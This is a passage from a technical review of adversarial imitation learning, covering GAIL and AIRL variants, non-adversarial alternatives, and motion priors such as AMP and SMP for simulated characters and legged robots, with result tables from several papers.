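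**Off-policy learning.** The off-policy algorithms SAC, TD3 and D4PG performed about equally well and needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO. Keeping all of the agent's past experience worked best, both for training the policy and as negative examples for the discriminator. Starting from a cloned policy helped very little. The policy usually got worse at once, because its first updates came from an untrained discriminator and value network.

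### Why human demonstrations changed the rankings

Orsini and colleagues compared human and synthetic demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks. With human demonstrations, the −log(1 − D) reward did better than the log-odds reward, and smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularization helped more than with synthetic ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states improved results on most synthetic datasets but made them worse on the human ones.

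A discriminator can easily overfit to habits that distinguish people from trained policies. People may pause to think, so the most common action in a given state is to do nothing, and the action that matters is rare. Their choices may also depend on what happened earlier, which a policy that responds only to the current state can't reproduce.

The way people recorded these demonstrations made exact imitation even harder. Demonstrators could stop whenever they thought the task was done, and some demonstrations lasted more than 200 steps, but every agent had to continue for exactly 200. An agent may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, which would explain why the demonstrators' actions were unhelpful.

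Orsini and colleagues think that a bounded divergence works better with this mismatch. Suppose an agent copies the expert perfectly 90% of the time but spends the other 10% in states the expert never visits. The reverse KL divergence, which the log-odds reward minimizes, is then infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL's reward minimizes, is about 0.04 out of a maximum of 0.69.

Two environments are too few to establish a general rule about human data, and the scores are imperfect measures of imitation. The door task gives its highest reward for a fully open door, but people sometimes stopped slightly short of that, and some hammer demonstrations probably failed. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the field's usual evidence. Most comparisons between GAIL, AIRL and their successors use demonstrations from trained agents, so their rankings may not hold for the human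 demonstrations that imitation learning is supposed to make useful.

### Is the adversary worth the trouble?

Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend considering non-adversarial methods first. They compared seven algorithms on four simulated bodies, tuned each with the same budget, and trained the policies with PPO wherever the method needed reinforcement learning. Three of the alternatives to GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL build a reward without a trained classifier:

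- Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the expert's pairs, minus its average similarity to the agent's own.
- Random expert distillation (RED) trains one network to copy the output of a fixed, random network on expert data, and gives a high reward wherever the copy is accurate.
- Disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL) trains several cloned policies and rewards the agent for staying where they agree.

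These are average final scores over five runs:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
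| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

GMMIL was the only newer method that did consistently well, but cloning beat it on two of the four bodies. GMMIL compares every agent pair with every expert pair, so it was the slowest method and used over 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the others.

The experiment probably understates what GAIL can do. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave it the log-odds reward and left out the absorbing state, a combination that can teach a poor agent to fall over early. GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper looks like that failure, and Wang also got a score near zero on Hopper using PPO with the same reward. Removing the adversary may not be enough by itself, since RED and DRIL both did far worse than AIRL on HalfCheetah. Chirra and colleagues describe results for two other non-adversarial methods, ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, as mixed, and note that they are harder to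 adapt to demonstrations that contain only states.

There is also a theoretical case for adversarial methods when demonstrations are scarce. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) study problems in which any wrong action leads to a bad state the agent can never leave, as when a fall ends a walking robot's episode. For a problem with |S| states, N demonstrations, H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove that an adversarial method based on total variation distance falls short of the expert by at most about min{1, √(|S|/N)}. The shortfall is therefore at most roughly one step's reward, even with 1,000 steps and one demonstration. The known bound for cloning grows with H².

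The advantage over cloning comes from matching later states. Suppose episodes start in X or Y, but every demonstration happens to start in X. Cloning learns nothing about what to do in Y. An adversarial agent that starts in Y can learn the right action because only that action leads to the states the expert occupies at the next step. The last step has no later states to match, but an error there reduces the total reward by at most 1.

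This guidance disappears if actions don't affect later states. Xu and colleagues construct problems in which every state leads only to itself, so each step is a separate imitation problem, and the shortfall again grows in proportion to H. Their theory covers finite problems and doesn't establish whether neural networks will find the solution. It supports adversarial imitation for tasks like walking, where mistakes have lasting consequences, but Arulkumaran and Lillrank's practical objections still apply to those tasks.

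### Control theory and diffusion models

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a dynamical system and finds that GAIL cannot settle at the desired point, where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator D outputs 1/2 everywhere. GAIL's entropy bonus keeps the policy from staying there, though the discriminator can. *C-GAIL* adds a correction for each network and proves that, in a simplified one-step problem, the corrected training converges if it starts close enough to this point.

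Correcting the policy requires the expert's action probabilities, which are unknown. The practical algorithm therefore corrects only the discriminator, by adding a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)², and has no convergence guarantee. It was tested with four demonstrations and five runs on each of five simulated bodies. With the penalty, Discriminator-Actor-Critic reached the expert's score about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and its performance swings on Ant were about a tenth as large. Adding the penalty to ordinary GAIL raised its Ant score from 2,087 to 2,411, level with the expert.

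These gains are large, but they don't confirm the theory, since the practical version doesn't fix the policy's problem. Ho and Ermon also set the policy's entropy bonus to zero on almost every task, so that bonus can't be the only cause of instability. C-GAIL's penalty closely resembles one of the regularizers in the larger study by Orsini and colleagues, which rewards the discriminator for uncertain outputs. Near D = 1/2, their best weight for that regularizer, 0.03, is equivalent to k = 0.12, within the range of 0.1 to 10 tried for C-GAIL. The regularizer did worse than spectral normalization in their study, partly because it was sensitive to the learning rate.

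Other researchers have replaced the classifier with a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise added to a sample. It predicts the noise well for samples that resemble its training data, so a low error suggests expert behavior. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that an agent can exploit a frozen diffusion model by finding states that look nothing like the expert's but still have a low error. These methods therefore keep training the model against the agent.

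*DiffAIL* (2023) puts the prediction error inside GAIL's discriminator. Its experiments used a single demonstration and five runs per task. *SD2AIL* (2025) uses a similar discriminator that averages exp(−error) over many noise levels. *DRAIL* (2024) gives the network a label, "expert" or "agent", and measures its error under each. The discriminator's output, D, is the sigmoid of the agent-label error minus the expert-label error. If the agent-label error is 0.9 and the expert-label error is 0.2, D is about 0.67, and the log-odds reward is the difference, 0.7.

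According to *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), DRAIL's reward is more robust than an ordinary discriminator's and overfits less to the demonstrations. *Stack more levels* (2026) applies DRAIL to human data, using 50 recordings for each of three styles of playing Super Mario. The agents had already learned each style from a hand-written reward, so they did not have to learn the game from scratch with the discriminator. The paper adds DRAIL's reward to the hand-written one to make their play more human-like.

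### A reward function found by search

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better function to convert the discriminator's output into a reward, without changing the discriminator itself. On Space Invaders, the game they used for the search, agents trained with the new function scored 12.5% higher than those trained with GAIL's, and their behavior was 20% closer to the expert's in Wasserstein distance. They used ten demonstrations and 16 runs. The function also outperformed GAIL's on other games and with a reinforcement learning algorithm not used in the search.

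They attribute the improvement to how little it pays for bad behavior. At log-odds of −2, typical of random actions, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value at zero, while the discovered reward is under 1% of its own. Its advantage depends on the regularizer, however. These are average scores on three small arcade games, where 1 is the expert's score:

| Regularizer | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
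|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Bonus for uncertain outputs | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalization was the best regularizer on the robot tasks but by far the worst for GAIL here. One possible reason is that it pushes the log-odds toward zero, where GAIL's reward varies little relative to its average. Between log-odds of −0.5 and 0.5, GAIL's reward roughly doubles, while the discovered reward more than quadruples. Chirra and colleagues took the regularizers' settings from Orsini and colleagues without retuning them for games, which may also have contributed.

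### Radar and poker

Two recent methods aim for both a useful reward and stable training. One, by Ghanem and colleagues, updates a cost function after each new observation of the expert. It lowers the cost of what the expert just did and raises the cost of what the agent just did. It scales each update by an estimate of the loss's curvature, so it needs no fixed learning rate. Like Kim and Bengio's energy model, it leaves out the importance weights, so its gradient can be wrong until the agent's behavior matches the cost.

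Given the states from one expert trajectory, Ghanem and colleagues' method averaged 0.68 of the expert's score over training on Mountain Car across 12 runs, compared with 0.25 for the best competitor. On HalfCheetah it averaged 0.50 while every competitor was negative, but on Hopper its lead was negligible. In a simulated pursuit, a target had to infer the goal of the radar chasing it. A radar that followed the goal inferred by their method scored 925 on the true reward, compared with 423 for guided cost learning and 197 for AIRL. Ghanem and colleagues replaced the competitors' usual policies with their own method's planner, so the results may not show those methods at their best. The averages also measure speed of learning more than final quality. Computing the curvature becomes computationally demanding for large networks, and theirs had at most 128 hidden units in a layer.

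*Hybrid-AIRL* adds a cloning loss to AIRL's policy training. Because cloning quickly makes the agent resemble the expert, the method also adds noise to the agent's actions before passing them to the discriminator, so that every batch still contains some bad behavior. If the true rewards of the demonstrations are known, the discriminator can also learn from those rewards.

The main test was heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker, using more than a million recorded decisions by strong human players. The researchers trained new agents on each learned reward and had them play against an agent trained on actual winnings. Across a million simulated tournaments, the Hybrid-AIRL agent won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand; professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. The AIRL agent lost 693. A player who folded every hand would lose 750, so AIRL's reward was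 almost useless. Hybrid-AIRL used no true rewards in poker, so its improvement over AIRL came from the cloning loss and the noise.

Hybrid-AIRL passed this retraining test in the game where it learned the reward. The opponent was a default agent from a software library, which is much easier to beat than a strong human player. The data contained no folds, since players who fold never reveal their cards. As in AIRL's state-action form, the reward is not guaranteed to work under different dynamics. On Mountain Car, a cloning weight of about 0.1 helped, while training the policy by cloning alone kept the discriminator from learning a meaningful reward. The researchers add that the weight that produces the best policy may not produce the best reward for training a new agent.

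## Adversarial motion priors for animated characters and legged robots

Animators and roboticists can usually write a short reward for what they want a body to do, such as moving at a target speed. Writing a reward for natural movement is much harder, because rules such as symmetry or low effort suit only some movements and need careful balancing for each task. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combines a hand-written task reward for what a simulated character should do with a style reward for how it should move. The style reward comes from a discriminator trained on motion clips, called an adversarial motion prior (AMP).

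*Learning human behaviors from motion capture* (2017) had already applied GAIL to recordings of people. According to Peng and colleagues, the movements from such early systems looked much worse than those from motion tracking, which uses a hand-written reward to compare the character's pose with a particular frame of a clip at every moment. But tracking needs something to choose the right clip for each situation, while AMP uses unlabeled clips and doesn't require anyone to choose between them.

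### How the style reward works

Motion capture records an actor's pose but not the muscle forces that produced it, so a discriminator can't compare actions. AMP's discriminator therefore takes two consecutive states, s and s′, as input. Because the human actor's body differs from the simulated one, the character may be unable to reproduce some recorded transitions exactly.

For each state, the discriminator receives only the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet, with no information about the task. The character's own position and facing direction define the coordinates, so a step north and a step east give the discriminator the same input.

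The choice of features affects what the character learns. Without velocity features, a character that should have rolled tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

In this section, D is a score and not a probability. AMP trains it by regression toward 1 for transitions from the clips and −1 for transitions from the character. The loss is

average of (D − 1)² over the clips + average of (D + 1)² over the character's transitions + (w/2) × average of ‖∇D‖² over the clips.

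The last term is a gradient penalty with weight w = 10. Peng and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that this one mattered most, with training fluctuating widely without it. They chose squared errors because the usual classification loss flattens when the discriminator is confident.

Let p be the density of a transition in the clips and q its density in the character's behavior. Leaving out the gradient penalty, the best score is (p − q)/(p + q). This is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that an ordinary discriminator would output. The style reward is

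max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²).

A score of 1 gives a reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. If the character matched the clips perfectly, every transition would receive 0.75, so this reward becomes constant just as GAIL's does. It is also never negative, so it has the same survival bias.

The character's total reward is a weighted sum of the task and style rewards. Peng and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5 in all their task experiments and trained the policy with PPO. The discriminator's negative examples came from a buffer of 100,000 past transitions, about 24 rounds of experience.

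### Trading style against speed

For a character that should move at speed v*, the task reward is exp(−0.25(v* − v)²), where v is its actual speed in the right direction. Suppose the target is 3 meters per second but the clips show only people walking at about 1. The scores in this example are invented:

| Movement | Task reward | Score, D | Style reward | Total, equal weights | Total, 0.9 task and 0.1 style |
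|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walk, 1 m/s | 0.37 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Hurried walk, 2 m/s | 0.78 | −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Clumsy run, 3 m/s | 1.00 | −0.8 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, the character does best with a hurried walk that misses the target speed by a third. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it does best with the clumsy run. The weights therefore set how much awkwardness the designer will accept for each extra meter per second. The clips contain no information about this tradeoff.

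The balance can also shift during training, because the discriminator gets better at recognizing the hurried walk once the character uses it most of the time. If the discriminator's score for the walk drops to −0.6, the total reward with equal weights falls to 0.57, and the clumsy run becomes the better choice.

A real experiment by Peng and colleagues shows the same conflict. They gave a humanoid target speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second. With only walking clips, it never ran and reached 0.46 of the maximum task return. With only running clips, it couldn't slow down enough and reached 0.63. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it reached 0.90. It walked at about 1 meter per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. The task reward was the same each time, so the gait changes came largely from the clips.

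### Zombies, soccer and obstacle courses

The characters were a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), a Tyrannosaurus with 59 and a dog with 64. Training a policy took 100 to 300 million samples, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. These are some of the humanoid's results, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Motion clips | Total length | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
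| Follow a direction at 1 m/s | Zombie walk | 18 s | 0.94 |
| Reach a location | Walking, jogging, running | 434 s | 0.63 |
| Reach a location | Zombie walk | 18 s | 0.50 |
| Dribble a ball to a location | Walking, jogging, running | 434 s | 0.78 |
| Dribble a ball to a location | Zombie walk | 18 s | 0.60 |
| Approach a target and punch it | Walking, punching | 248 s | 0.73 |
| Cross an obstacle course | Running, leaping, rolling | 22 s | 0.27 |
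| Cross stepping stones | Cartwheels | 14 s | 0.43 |

The returns measure only task performance, with a maximum possible value of 1. They aren't comparable between tasks, because a character that starts far from its target can't earn the maximum.

The humanoid learned to combine clips in new ways. It learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed anyone doing this, because the task reward made walking useful at a distance and punching useful nearby. When the dataset also included clips of people getting up, the humanoid learned to recover from falls. If it fell forward, it tucked into a roll to stand up sooner, a move that didn't appear in the clips.

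Walking and waving at the same time was harder. When trained on separate clips of each motion, the humanoid learned to combine them, but it sometimes moved unnaturally, particularly when it had to raise its hand high. When trained only on waving clips, it shuffled clumsily in the required direction.

Peng and colleagues also compared AMP with a two-level controller. Its lower level first learned skills from the same clips, using 300 million samples, and its upper level then learned to choose among them for each task. Once the lower level was trained, the controller learned new tasks faster than AMP, but its movements were less natural because the upper level could select combinations of skills that the lower level had not been trained on.

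### How AMP compares with motion tracking

To compare their method directly with tracking, Peng and colleagues dropped the task reward and trained characters to imitate 20 clips, one at a time. Each clip lasted between half a second and three seconds. They aligned the timing of the character's motion with the actor's, then measured the average distance between the character's joints and the actor's.

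Tracking was more accurate on 18 of the 20 clips. The error for walking was 1.8 centimeters with tracking and 3.0 with AMP, and for a backflip it was 7.6 and 15.0. AMP did better only on a spin and a side flip. Peng and colleagues call the results comparable in quality, which is fair for most clips but generous for the backflip. Tracking has an advantage because it uses the specific frame the character should match at each moment, while AMP only scores whether a movement could have come from the clip.

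That difference also helps explain AMP's worst result. The character shuffled forward to avoid falling instead of doing a front flip. Survival bias probably contributed, since a failed flip would have ended the episode. A tracking method can stop the episode as soon as the pose strays too far from the current frame, but AMP has no current frame to compare with.

### Copying only a few of the clips

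An AMP policy trained on a large and varied dataset tends to imitate only a small part of it, even when other movements in the dataset might suit the task better. Peng and colleagues identify this as mode collapse, a common problem with GANs in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample.

An ideal discriminator would discourage this. Suppose half the clips show trotting and half show cantering, but the character always trots. The ideal discriminator would score trotting at (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1), or about −0.33, which gives a style reward of 0.56. It would score cantering at 1, so the character would get a higher reward by cantering. But the character's early attempts to learn to canter may resemble neither gait, so a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck trotting.

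Using only some of the clips isn't always a failure, since a character that has to sprint doesn't need clips of slow walking. But AMP's discriminator can't adjust for this. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* that it compares the character with the same set of clips whatever the situation. A slow walk looks natural, but it is poor guidance for a humanoid whose target is far away.

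Their method learns a relevance score R for each combination of situation and clip. A movement counts as relevant to a situation if it had a positive advantage there. Each clip then receives a weight proportional to exp(αR), where a larger α favors high-scoring clips more strongly. Suppose a walking clip and a running clip have scores of 0.2 and 0.8 when the target is far away, and α is 2. The weights, scaled to average 1, are 0.46 and 1.54, so the running clip counts more than three times as much.

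A small extra network trains on the weighted clips and adjusts the discriminator's output for each situation. The original discriminator keeps training as usual.

The adjusted prior raised the task return on all five simulated humanoid tasks in the paper, including dribbling and dodging balls. On four of them, the humanoid also needed less training to reach a set level of performance. The gains remained when Mo and colleagues made the dataset severely unbalanced. But because the weights depend on what helped with the task, this prior no longer measures only how natural a movement looks.

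### A robot dog that learned from a German Shepherd

A simulated robot rewarded only for speed may learn unnatural movements, such as thrashing its legs or hitting the ground hard, that exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. These movements could break a real robot. Roboticists usually add many penalties to prevent them, and tuning the penalties takes a lot of work.

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tried replacing the penalties with a motion prior on the A1, a four-legged robot. The entire dataset was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, which they adapted to the robot's proportions. The task reward measured only how well the robot followed speed and turning-rate commands. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward had a weight of 0.35.

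They trained the policy in 5,280 simulated environments at once, gathering about 4.2 years of experience in 16 hours on a single graphics processor. To prepare the policy for hardware, they used domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics so that the policy can't rely on any one version. They changed the ground's friction, added or removed up to a kilogram of mass, varied the motor gains by 15%, and pushed the robot at random.

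For comparison, they trained one policy on the task reward alone and another with 13 hand-written style terms, including penalties for collisions and high torque. They measured efficiency by the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to cover the same distance.

| Measure and type of style reward | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
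|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reached, motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed reached, hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed reached, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

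The policy without a style reward followed the speed commands most accurately, but it did so by vibrating the robot's feet against the ground and used several times as much energy as the other policies. Escontrela and colleagues considered it too violent to try on the real robot.

With the motion prior, the robot used 21% to 32% less energy than with the hand-written terms, although it always moved a little slower than commanded. Its reward did not measure energy. Escontrela and colleagues think the robot used less because it imitated a dog, and evolution has made dogs' gaits efficient. That is plausible, but the comparison involves only one set of hand-written terms, and a larger penalty for torque might have reduced the difference. The figures also come from simulation.

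On the real A1, the policy followed changing commands and a route with sharp turns, even though the dog in the data never moved at those particular speeds. One policy produced several gaits. The robot paced at 0.8 m/s, trotted at 1.7 m/s, and switched from a pace to a canter when the command jumped from 1 to 2 m/s. In each stride of the canter, all four feet were briefly off the ground. The hardware results are example runs without success rates, so they show that the policy can transfer but not how reliably.

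### Humanoid robots

On recent humanoids, motion priors have mostly supplemented hand-written rewards. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes Cosmo, a humanoid with a decorative shell that could break. Its reward combines AMP with terms for moving smoothly, protecting the shell from impacts, and the walking task itself. The researchers removed these groups one at a time and found each to be critical.

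The style reward can also be a small share of the total reward. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 human walking clips and gives the task reward a weight of 0.9 and the AMP reward a weight of 0.1. It treats energy efficiency as a separate problem and tests the motion prior and the energy-saving method individually and together. *DAMP* (2026) changes the balance between task and style rewards during training. It also addresses the problem that a real humanoid's sensors measure only part of its state.

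AMP's features describe positions and speeds but not forces, and two robots can trace the same path with their feet while one lands much harder. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) notes that the style reward makes a robot follow the kinematic pattern of its reference motion, and adds a reward for softening impacts.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, instead changed the discriminator's inputs to the motion of the center of mass, momentum and contact forces over a short window of time. A human motion clip doesn't include this information, so they generated the reference data by trajectory optimization, which computes motions from a model of the robot's physics. The largest push from which the humanoid recovered 80% of the time was 16.7% stronger than with AMP, recovery took 47.9% less time, and the error in following speed commands fell by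 35.4%.

In this case, the reference data comes from an optimizer whose objective engineers chose, rather than from recordings of real movement. The discriminator still rewards the robot for moving like the examples. A motion prior can therefore favor any kind of movement that designers can supply examples of, including stable as well as natural movement.

### What a motion prior claims to measure

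A motion prior is meant to measure only how closely a movement resembles a dataset, whereas AIRL's reward is meant to capture what the expert wants. The style reward doesn't need to distinguish whether an actor in a walking clip is heading for the door or following a director's instructions, because the task reward supplies the goal.

This makes many objections to discriminator rewards less serious. It doesn't matter that the reward can't explain the actor's behavior, or that the character never matches the clips exactly. But if the discriminator really measures natural movement, it should also work as a reward for a character it didn't train with.

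Peng and colleagues thought it should be possible in principle to reuse a trained prior for a new task, since the discriminator receives no information about the task. But they thought the discriminator might become specialized in one policy's mistakes, because its negative examples come from a policy that is learning one particular task. In their own experiments they trained a new prior for every policy.

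### Freezing AMP's discriminator

In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining test on AMP's discriminators, training each new policy on the same task as the old one. The first four rows of this table show the task return, where 1 is the maximum. The last row shows the average error when imitating six single clips.

| Test | No motion prior | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
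| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Matching a target speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Single-clip error | – | 4.6 cm | 24.6 cm |

The frozen discriminator did worse than no motion prior on all four tasks. Its error was moderately higher than AMP's for a walking clip (4.4 centimeters versus 2.8) but much higher for a spin kick (32.4 centimeters versus 4.9).

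Another experiment measured task performance and style separately. Characters had to reach a location while moving in one of 12 styles, such as walking with high knees or with arms spread like an airplane's wings. Mu and colleagues used a separate classifier to check each character's style. With ordinary AMP, the average task return was 0.87 and the average style accuracy was 96%. With the frozen discriminator, the task return fell to 0.77 and the style accuracy to about 20%. In the airplane style, characters trained with the frozen discriminator completed the task as well as those trained with ordinary AMP, but none of their movement had the right style.

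The frozen discriminator also became less accurate as each new policy trained, which suggests that the policy found unnatural movements that the discriminator misclassified as natural. Joint training would have corrected these errors.

Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial priors can't be reused effectively, even for the same task. Their evidence is strong for a single discriminator saved at the end of ordinary AMP training. They did not try the remedies that helped GAIL-style rewards pass similar tests, such as averaging discriminators from many stages of training.

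### A discriminator with one positive example

Some newer methods use the discriminator for a different purpose. *ADD* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) uses one for motion tracking, where the reward is normally a hand-written weighted sum of errors in position, rotation, speed and so on. Its discriminator receives the difference between the character's state and the reference state. Perfect tracking gives a difference of zero, so zero is the only positive example needed.

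During training, the discriminator focuses on the combinations of errors that are hardest for the character to remove, so a designer has far fewer settings to tune. Characters learned acrobatic movements about as accurately as with the best tracking methods. However, the discriminator weights the errors by adapting to the current policy, so the method solves the problem of choosing weights but not the problem of reuse.

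### Energy functions learned before training starts

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* learns its reward entirely from motion clips before policy training begins, so the reward can't become specialized in the policy's mistakes. It adds random noise to transitions from the clips and trains a network whose gradient points from each noisy transition back toward the original. The network's output is highest near the clips and serves as the style reward.

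The amount of noise determines how far from the clips the reward is reliable. Suppose every transition in the clips has the value 0. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, training would almost never include a value beyond 2, so the network's output at 5 would be arbitrary. A standard deviation of 5 would cover that region but blur the details near 0. NEAR therefore learns a reward for each of many noise levels. The character starts with the reward for a high noise level and moves to lower levels as it improves, or back to a higher one if it gets worse.

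The table compares NEAR with AMP over five runs. Neither method used a task reward, and a lower error is better.

| Motion | Number of clips | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR performed about as well as AMP when there were plenty of clips, but worse when there was only one. AMP's classifier can work with very little data because it only has to separate two groups, whereas NEAR has to learn the whole distribution. NEAR matched the smoothness of the human recordings more closely than AMP did for four of the six motions. It also achieved a higher task return than AMP in two of three tests that combined a style with a goal.

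The reward networks stay fixed, but switching noise levels changes the reward during training, and the character's return often dropped after a switch. A single fixed noise level worked about as well as switching for walking and running, but it was clearly worse for the crane pose, with an error of 1.38 compared with 0.94 for switching.

### Score-matching motion priors

Mu and colleagues designed their own method, the score-matching motion prior (SMP), specifically for reuse. They first train a diffusion model on short windows of motion, usually ten frames long. To score a character's movement, they add known noise to a window of it and have the model predict that noise. The style reward is

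exp(−w × squared prediction error),

which lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the movement resembles the clips. The model stays frozen while policies train.

Earlier methods with similar rewards performed worse than adversarial training. Two changes seem to account for much of SMP's improvement over them. The earlier methods picked a random noise level each time, so the same movement could earn very different rewards. SMP instead averages the errors at three fixed levels out of 50. The higher levels stay reliable when the character moves badly, and the lower ones pick up finer errors. For a backflip, this reduced the tracking error from 19.5 centimeters to 6.9. With random levels, characters tended to stand still or fall backward.

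SMP also divides the error at each noise level by its running average. Without this step, the backflip error was 27.9 centimeters and results varied much more between runs. The running average can change as the policy trains, so the reward's scale may still drift a little even though the diffusion model is fixed.

On single clips, the frozen prior's average error was 4.6 centimeters, the same as that of AMP, whose discriminator kept training. Mu and colleagues then trained one prior on running clips and reused it for three tasks. The task returns were 0.91 for steering, 0.79 for reaching a location and 0.73 for dodging a ball, all higher than AMP's. The characters learned to jump out of the ball's way, although the clips contained no jumps or dodges.

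Another prior, trained on 20 hours of motion in 100 styles, could produce any of those styles on request. Across the 12 styles in the earlier test, its accuracy was 96%, the same as AMP's, but AMP needed a separate discriminator for each style. Mu and colleagues also blended the airplane style for the upper body with high knees for the lower body, and a character learned the combination without any clips of it.

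SMP doesn't need the original clips once its diffusion model is trained, which helps if the recordings are private or too large to keep. AMP starts its training episodes from poses in the clips, while SMP generates starting poses with the same diffusion model. However, SMP takes more computation. Training one character to reach locations in a high-knees style took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 with AMP, partly because SMP's model had to cover all 100 styles.

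Mu and colleagues also tested the method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. With policies trained in simulation, the robot walked where it was told to go, regained its balance after pushes and performed a spin kick. The robot runs only the policy, so during training the diffusion model can use information that the robot's sensors don't provide, such as the exact positions of its hands and feet.

Other researchers have adopted frozen priors. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes a version of SMP that scores a robot's planned actions instead of its body movements. *RuN* (2025) describes Generative Motion Priors, in which a frozen model of human motion produces reference trajectories for a humanoid during training. It reports more natural and stable movement than with adversarial priors, but the policy still has to balance imitation, stability and the task.

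Policies trained with SMP's frozen prior can also suffer mode collapse, settling on a few of the available movements, especially when the dataset is large. When Mo and colleagues applied their relevance weights to both SMP and AMP, SMP's task returns rose on all five tasks, though generally by less than AMP's. The diffusion model stayed frozen, but the extra network had to train on the original clips alongside the policy for each new task, which makes their version less reusable than the original SMP.
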